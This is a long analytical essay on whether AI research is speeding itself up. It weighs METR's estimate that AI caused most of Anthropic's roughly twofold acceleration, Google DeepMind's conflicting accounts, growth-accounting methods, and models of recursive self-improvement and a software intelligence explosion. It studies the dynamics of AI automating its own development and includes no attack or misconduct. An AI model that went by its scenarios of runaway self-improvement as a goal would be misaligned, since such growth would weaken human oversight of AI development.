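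On 1 September, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in the same edition, so the gain was 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 a year. Using the June score for Mythos 5 would have given a gain of only 0.7 points and made it seem that progress had nearly stopped. Anthropic now described the Mythos Preview jump as probably "a one-time event", which was a reasonable reading of the scores for released models.

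But Anthropic already had models that weren't in the chart. The Indian Express reports that one unreleased model, Model 2, finished training in July and another in August or September. Anthropic had warned that its indicators would be slow to show a very recent acceleration. Later that month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By November, METR's estimate, which included unreleased models, was higher, at 1.9 times. METR also thought Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

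Part of those ratios still comes from the jump, because a jump steepens a straight line fitted through it, as in the specimen criterion. With six evenly spaced models in a year, a jump of 5.8 points halfway through would give a slope about 1.5 times the old rate. A lasting change explains a ratio of 1.9 better than a jump alone does, but the lower end of METR's 95% interval was 1.5, about what the jump alone would give. dprkay's redrawn chart is the strongest sign that the jump doesn't fully explain the steeper trend, because the recent trend remained steep even without the Mythos models.

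### Rules for judging a jump

An analyst should estimate the change in level and the slope together, from the same edition of the index, and report an interval for each. A model that allows the slope to change but not the level will treat a jump in scores as a steeper slope. If the interval for the new slope includes the old rate, the analyst should report that scores have jumped and that the new pace is unknown.

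**The analyst should wait for later models** until at least three more have set records after the one that stood out, spread over six months or more. Even three would be too few to confirm a doubling in Marlow's case, where each score has an error of 3 points. The analyst should include internal models where the lab allows it, and date all models in the same way. In April, for example, Todd noted that the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would become three if he counted to a full public release. At the old rate, scores rise by 1.1 points a month.

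If a second lab's scores rise by a similar amount at about the same time, the jump is less likely to come from tuning, lucky timing or a catch-up at one lab. The two rises could still have a shared cause, such as a new training method or a change to the index. If the claim is about one lab alone, the second lab serves as a comparison and need not show the same rise, because one lab can speed up by itself.

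To check whether an acceleration depends on one release, the analyst should drop each model in turn and see whether the acceleration remains. In April 2026, it would have disappeared without Mythos Preview. A claim that depends on one model should be provisional. The analyst should also drop whole families of benchmarks, because a jump in cyber skills or coding can raise an index without much progress elsewhere.

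### The records of November 2026

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174 on the public Epoch index, beating the record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. At the baseline rate of 14 points a year, the record should have reached about 168 by 9 November, but Fable 5.2 scored nearly 6 points more than that. This implies a rate of about 27 points a year over those five months, almost double the baseline. GPT-6 Astra alone would have pushed the trial CUSUM from the previous section past its limit, but that chart measures levels, so a jump at one release could also have pushed it past.

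The result doesn't depend on a single model. Without Fable 5.2, the record is still about 174, set by GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is still slightly above the old trend when both of those models are excluded. OpenAI's best score rose from 161.7 in April to about 174 in November, a rate of roughly 22 points a year. Because two developers reached similar scores, a lucky score or tuning at Anthropic is an unlikely explanation.

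A larger model doesn't seem to explain the whole jump either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 is also up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Its gains over Fable 5.1 were uneven. Its score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a coding benchmark and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a benchmark for controlling a simulated robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found it not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for long or difficult tasks. A high index score can therefore come from progress on hard problems that many users never notice.

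Index revisions are another reason for caution, because they can change a model's score. Fable 5 scored 161 on the Epoch index in July and 162.5 in the September edition, and the November scores come from a later edition. Revisions to other indices can be much larger. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June and 60 in July, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. Comparing that November score with Fable 5's June score would suggest almost no progress.

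The near tie also can't show whether the new pace will last, because two models released about a week apart give almost no information about a slope. The best score should reach about 188 by May 2027 if the doubled pace continues, but only about 181 if the November records were a jump and the old rate resumes. That gap is much larger than Epoch AI's usual scatter of 1.2 points, so a few more records in a single edition of the index should make the difference clear.

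## Finding out whether AI caused the speed-up

Even if later models confirm the faster pace, their scores won't show what caused it. A lab can speed up because it has more chips, more staff, better data, a new training method or AI that does part of the research, and several of these often change at once. For example, a lab that raises a few billion dollars buys chips and hires researchers in the same year. Its next model may be trained with a new method and then write much of the code for the model after it.

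The effects of different causes can also multiply. Suppose a new method alone would make Marlow's progress 1.3 times as fast, AI assistance alone 1.5 times as fast, and the two together 1.95 times as fast. Counting AI first credits it with 0.5 of the extra 0.95, or 53%, while counting the method first credits AI with 0.65, or 68%. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who gives AI's share as a percentage needs a rule for dividing the joint effect. One common rule takes the average, which here is about 61%.

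### Ways to separate the causes

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among its inputs, and an analyst can do the same for a lab. Suppose Marlow's training compute quadruples every year, which is two doublings, and each doubling adds 3.5 points to its score. Compute then accounts for 7 of Marlow's usual 14 points a year, and better software accounts for the other 7. If the pace rises to 28 points while compute still quadruples, software must account for 21. If software still added only 7 points, compute would have to grow 64-fold in a year to explain the new pace, and anyone with access to Marlow's records would notice that growth.

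The next step is to divide the software gains among their causes. Suppose software progress rises with the square root of the product of labour and experimental chips, and Marlow has 1.5 times as much of each as its old growth would have given it. Software should then improve 1.5 times as fast, but it is improving 3 times as fast, which leaves a factor of 2 unexplained. AI assistance, a new method and better data could all contribute to that factor, and growth accounting can't separate their contributions because labs don't count them in units, as they do chips and people. Kwa estimated AI's contribution directly from Anthropic's code output, but only by assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

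The timing of a speed-up can rule out some causes. Anthropic reports that code output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. If AI assistance drives progress, capabilities should start improving faster some months after each change, since research and training take time. But other possible causes changed in the same years. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent pace of progress to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that method takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If progress stays fast after that point, reinforcement learning becomes a weaker explanation.

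Comparing developers removes causes that affect the whole industry. If Marlow goes from 14 to 28 points a year while a rival that barely uses agents goes from 14 to 18, shared causes explain about 4 of Marlow's 14 extra points. The other 10 come from something particular to Marlow, which could be its agents or catching up. Real rivals use agents too, so the comparison also removes some of AI's effect.

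An analyst can also compare research areas inside one lab. If AI is the main cause of the speed-up, and agents do most of the work on reinforcement learning but little on pretraining, reinforcement learning should have sped up more than pretraining. The difference would be misleading if the lab had assigned its agents to the areas that were already moving fastest.

The most direct test would be for Marlow to withdraw agents from half its teams, chosen at random, for three months. Even this could exaggerate AI's effect, because engineers used to agents may work more slowly without them than they did before agents were introduced. A test that needs fewer resources is to retrain a small model, leaving out one recent improvement at a time. The lab measures how much worse the model performs without each improvement and looks up whether a person or an AI found it.

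Such a record would stop people from overrating single discoveries. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. That calculation must have taken only about 5% of the training time. Anthropic tests each new model's ability to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These results are good evidence of what the models can do, but they don't measure how much faster Anthropic's real training runs became.

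Interviews can uncover things that no record contains, such as an idea a researcher would not have bothered to try without an agent. But researchers can only guess what the year would have been like without AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment combined several of these methods. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening on uncutnews.ch. METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because it would probably require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute.

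Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes:

- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which progress
- code output, spending on agents, and surveys of uplift by team
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

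METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed beforehand. These topics were wide-ranging but excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

METR asked how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were growing, and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Its figures for the first question differ because they cover different things.

| Speed-up | What the figure covers |
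|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main slope ratio: AECI growth since October 2025, divided by the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that ratio |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range across different choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Result with all developers' models included |
| About 2 | Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.3 or 3 | Values that would not surprise METR |

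The confidence interval covers noise under one set of choices, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing those choices. Rodriguez reports that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a result of around two. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. The judgement represents the view of most of the staff on the project, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within the team.

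### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Steady growth in compute already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so METR only had to check whether that growth had sped up. It had the internal figures to do so, but the public has to rely on its statement. Chips for experiments are a separate input, so a lab could increase those faster without changing how quickly its training runs grow.

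METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR called this number very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI contributes 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI's contribution the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast and accounts for 38% of the total. With the same 80% share, AI would make progress only 1.2 times as fast if the true speed-up were 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it were 3. These figures leave out the little help that AI already gave to the earlier pace.

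Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80%, but Rodriguez gives the outline. A hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think any of them can explain why it has lasted. This argument is strong against new data, which gives a one-off gain, but weaker against a breakthrough that leads to a series of further improvements, as reasoning models did. Hiring could have a lasting effect too, though METR could at least check the headcount.

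The published evidence that AI caused the speed-up is mostly about timing and mechanism. The faster pace appears to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours at a time. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal. One described promising directions that Anthropic found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR heard that most of the gain still came from AI assisting researchers, but it saw early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

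METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is likely because research takes time to affect the scores, so AI assistance can hardly explain an acceleration that appears as soon as the assistance becomes useful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so most of the research behind it must have taken place before October, while Claude could still do much less.

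Suppose that in late 2025 AI supplied 0.3 of the extra 0.9 and other causes supplied 0.6. If AI now supplies 0.72 and the pace is still 1.9, the other causes must have shrunk to 0.18 just as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if the early gains came from a training method whose benefits were running out, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted for reinforcement learning. If the other causes have not shrunk, the pace should now be about 2.3. A single trend line fitted to a year of scores can't distinguish these cases, but METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

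### The staff's twelvefold estimate

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. An uplift of 12 would be consistent with a doubled pace, which Cotra roughly calculated would require an uplift of about 10.

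METR nevertheless treated the polls as very weak evidence because, as Infobae explains, people answered with little effort, and a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company. METR's May survey of AI use (METR, 2026) supports this caution. It found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, but a median rise of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. Speed overstates value partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who makes twelve charts in the time one used to take has not contributed twelve times as much to the next model, especially if one chart was enough. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes an earlier Anthropic study of 132 engineers and researchers, in which 27% of the work done with Claude was on tasks that nobody would have done without it.

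The wording of the question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what Anthropic's earlier figure of 4 would have to mean. One plain reading is that the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. A twelvefold uplift would likewise mean twelve hours of work in each hour, which a person answering a quick Slack poll probably isn't picturing. METR (2026) had already found that an Anthropic staff survey in the February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people calibrate such answers badly.

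The doubling between polls is a little more informative than the 12, but the early users of an unreleased model may be its most enthusiastic, and they could become more so with each new model.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR gave three reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. First, some growth rates had risen recently, and an average over the whole year dilutes a late rise. Second, AI may automate more research tasks and speed progress up further. Third, the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. As a possible example, Rodriguez points out that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

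It also gave three reasons why the estimate might be too high. METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Progress on work that a computer can't check may have sped up less than the AECI. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline METR used, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6, even before adjusting for causes other than AI.

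The philosopher Toby Ord objected that part of the ratio comes from a one-off jump caused by Claude Mythos's much larger training run. After allowing for that jump, he calculated from the scores that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. (METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers comes from a different calculation.) Ord could be right even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a lab can put an unusually large share of its compute into one model while keeping its total on trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. His reply explains why METR kept its estimate, but it gives outsiders no new evidence to check.

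The comparison with other developers casts more serious doubt on AI as the main cause. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic had been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. If Anthropic was catching up, less of the speed-up was due to AI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced. However, public data can confirm only that Anthropic sped up, and provide very little evidence about why.

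OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also use agents heavily. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. If AI assistance were enough to double a lab's pace, OpenAI's should have risen more. OpenAI's pace may have already risen in 2024, making its baseline faster. Or Anthropic's agents may have been doing more of the work that limited the pace of research, but nobody outside the two companies can check this.

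### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, though they depended on some of that evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He thought the decision was right but said Anthropic was still weighing it.

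Mother Jones reports that one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and that Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and computing resources for its evaluations. It disclosed that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

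Despite the redactions, readers can partly check the slope ratio using released models and published AECI scores, but they have to take the 80% figure as expert testimony. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data, which makes wishful thinking less likely but doesn't make the share any more precise.

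McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap is a reasonable objection to publishing training methods, but a much weaker one to publishing ratios. For training compute, experimental compute and research staff, Anthropic could publish each growth rate after October 2025 as a multiple of the rate before, without telling rivals how to train a model.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the figures. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Staff handed 11.9% of changes entirely to agents in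 September, up from 7.5% in April. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

The result is weaker evidence against a speed-up than the headline suggests. The new rate is 1.3 times the old one, and METR would not be surprised to see that ratio at Anthropic either. A change of that size is easy to miss with about six months of scores. Google's break date is also six months later than METR's, so its baseline may already include part of any speed-up.

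Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 30 November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* reports that he attributed the faster pace of development and the gains in performance to advances in recursive self-improvement. The accounts may differ partly because of real changes after Google's report, since the company released further models, including Neon in November. But co-founder Sergey Brin was already saying in the week of the report that Gemini models were helping to create their successors, so later changes can't fully explain the difference.

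The two accounts may also refer to different things. AI can help a company release models more often, or improve one part of training, without measurably raising overall capability, as in the AlphaEvolve result. The incentives also differ. A safety report looks better if the risk is low, while an executive competing for customers and investors gains from describing rapid progress. The report's figures deserve more weight than the interview, which included no measurements.

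If Google has sped up less than Anthropic, that could support the view that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, because a lab that used agents less should have gained less from them. A DeepMind employee told Axios, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that the company had not prioritised agentic coding while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. But this is one person's account, and Google differs from Anthropic in many ways besides its use of agents.

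### Data that would reconcile the accounts

Anthropic and Google DeepMind used different indices, break dates and mixes of released and internal models. Comparing causes first requires scores for both companies' models on the same edition of one index, and the date each model finished training. The data below would then help to separate AI from the other explanations.

| Data from both companies | Expected if AI is the main cause | Expected if other causes dominate |
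|---|---|---|
| Growth of training and experimental compute | Near its old rate | Faster during the speed-up |
| Research staff | Near the old growth rate | A surge before the speed-up |
| Pace by research area | Fastest where agents do most of the work | Fastest where a new method or new data arrived |
| Source of each major improvement | A growing share from AI or from ideas that agents made cheap to test | Mostly a few human discoveries |
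| Teams without agents for three months | Much less progress | Little difference |
| Scores over the next year | Fast gains continue after early methods run out | Gains fall back towards the old rate |

The record of improvements would help most in explaining the past year, because it connects AI's work to gains in a trained model. Google could use it to test Kavukcuoglu's explanation on the models released since October. An outside evaluator could verify the record and publish only the share of total gain that came from AI, with a range for the improvements that people and AI made together.

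## Testing whether the acceleration sustains itself

Even if AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic, the company's progress could settle at a new, steady pace, as Marlow's did in its fourth and fifth years. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising because of AI's own contribution, while outside inputs such as chips and staff grow no faster than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that the pace must keep rising even if those inputs stop growing.

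Fast progress alone doesn't show that an acceleration sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they shrink. In Burtsev's model, a lab's number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and a lab can progress rapidly without its number ever passing 1.

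### How returns to research decide the outcome

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI work a lab gets from a fixed stock of chips, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Forethought's 2025 report explains the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than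 the workforce.

To generalise this, let *E* be cumulative effort and *S* software efficiency, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start:

*S* = *E*^*r*

Doubling *S* requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so the effort needed for each doubling also grows by that factor. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling *S* also doubles the effort the lab puts in each month. Each doubling therefore takes

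2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. This ratio is exactly 1 when *r* is 1, so growth is then steady. It is below 1 when *r* is higher, so growth accelerates, and above 1 when *r* is lower, so growth fades. The table starts from a doubling time of six months, Forethought's rough estimate for recent AI software.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for infinitely many |
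|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | Infinite |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 | 29 months |

At *r* = 1.5, the total is 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + …, or about 4.85 times the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more general ratio, 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* is below 1 if extra researchers get in each other's way or if research also depends on chips. The dividing line stays at *r* = 1, but doubling times shrink or grow more slowly. With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, the total rises from 4.85 to about 9.2 times the length of the first doubling.

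Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months.

### Why the infinite result can't be literal

The formula allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time only because *r* never changes. But software can get only so much out of a given set of chips, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI able to automate all AI research. They lower *r* by the same amount at each doubling. If *r* starts at 1.5 and the limit is ten factors of ten away, or about 33 doublings, *r* drops below 1 after 11 doublings. By then software is about 2,000 times as efficient as it was at the start, so the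 acceleration could produce enormous gains before it ends.

Their simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

Training time is another limit. If a new model takes three months to train, training new models can't improve software every few days. Forethought replies that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

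AI may also speed up only part of the process, and by Amdahl's law the other parts would then limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which for a while would look just like a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought reports the estimates below for individual fields, which all come from Epoch AI except the one for algorithms in general.

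| Field or source | Estimate of *r* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Covers the cost of training models, not of running them |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Far from today's leading AI |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not computing |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | Far from today's leading AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Far from today's leading AI |
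| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Infers effort from US programming jobs and degrees |
| Forethought, overall | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips | Adjustments rest on judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Adjustments rest on judgement |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | Assumes steady growth and uses older data |

Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to 2.1 if effort still tripled. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, the same efficiency gains imply a lower *r*. Nobody can tell from these data whether *r* is above 1 at a leading lab.

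Most of the estimates measure effort by the number of researchers, though the quality of researchers may have changed. Chips also became more plentiful throughout the period, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from larger experiments, which is why Forethought lowers its range for fixed hardware.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites a different analysis, by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which concludes that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas get harder to find even at *r* = 1.5.

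### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with another. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if labour grew but chips for experiments didn't, assuming both start out equally important.

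| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort, so a software-only explosion soon stops. Davidson and Houlden assume it is 1 and say this assumption is important. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

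Forethought gives several reasons why a fixed supply of chips might not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones early.

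The best reply is that some discoveries help only at large scale. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this gap is inherent to AI, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. In that case, a lab with a fixed supply of chips could look for other methods.

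METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this because, as quoted by Mowshowitz, its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

A lab could measure the elasticity by randomly giving some teams extra researchers, others extra chips and others both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents as the extra labour or asking managers how much faster their teams would go in each case. If doubling labour achieves almost nothing unless chips double too, experiments are the bottleneck.

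### Cotra's tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher uplift of about 10 depends on software's share of overall progress and labour's share of software progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 3 times as fast if it normally supplies half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Her range of 2 to 3 also allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Squaring that range to get a researcher uplift of 4 to 9 assumes that labour and experimental chips have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1.

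The last step, up to about 10, is needed because a faster lab also uses up the easy improvements faster, while its human workforce still grows at the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace.

The result is sensitive to each of these assumptions. The first row below uses a threefold software pace, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Uplift needed |
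|---|---|
| Software improves 3 times as fast; labour and chips matter equally | 9 |
| Software normally supplies two thirds of progress, not half | 6 |
| AI makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, not twice | 5 |
| The lab has 1.5 times as many chips for experiments as on its old trend | 6 |
| Labour has a weight of one third instead of one half | 27 |
| The pace has lasted six months and *r* is 4 | 18 |
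| The pace has lasted six months and *r* is 1 | 144 |

The weight of one third is plausible. If a lab spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models.

The bottom two rows show that the last step can matter more than all the others. If software normally doubles every six months, tripling the pace gives three doublings in six months. At *r* = 1, the two extra doublings make each further improvement 4 times as hard. Software progress then needs 12 times the usual research effort, which takes 12 squared, or 144, times the labour. Nobody thinks Anthropic's staff work 144 times as fast. An uplift of about 10 is consistent with six months at 2.5 times the normal software pace, but only if *r* is about 4, the top of Forethought's range before it adjusts for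 fixed chips.

So if the pace doubled and the uplift is about 10, either returns to research are unusually high or something besides faster labour helped. High returns would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely. The calculation is also some evidence against a severe shortage of chips for experiments, because at an elasticity of 0.5 no uplift, however large, could make software improve 3 times as fast.

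A tenfold uplift is also a much larger change than a tenfold speed-up in one task. In one case Kwa considers, Anthropic's researchers write code at least 23 times as fast but produce only 8 times as much, because they shift their time to other bottlenecks.

### How strong the loop is today

Using *r* alone assumes that AI does all the research. When people still do part of it, doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. The strength of the loop is then *r* multiplied by the number of doublings of research effort per doubling of software efficiency. A strength above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

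Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of software adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. If *r* is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for the acceleration to sustain itself, or grow about 15% per point. They compare this with Anthropic's survey, in which staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from early 2025, when AI's benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. The ratio of the two rates gives a loop strength of about 0.56, and the true value is probably lower because the fourfold figure is probably too high.

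If *r* were 2 instead of 1, the same 9% would put the loop slightly above 1. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The effect of each new point is probably also growing, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

A loop with a strength below 1 can still make progress much faster. At a strength of 0.5, each improvement from outside leads to another half as large, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of twice the original improvement. In the simplest version of the model, a loop of strength *f* multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − *f*). Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, warns that a twofold speed-up could lead to a fourfold one and then an eightfold one. Lasting speed-ups of those sizes would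 need strengths of only 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The loop can strengthen for years as AI takes over more of the work and still not reach 1.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength today at 0.1 to 0.2. The formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar answer if AI multiplies the value of research work by 1.4 to 2, as technical workers told METR in its May survey, instead of by 4. The strength is then 0.14 to 0.28, and the loop would have to be about 4 to 7 times stronger.

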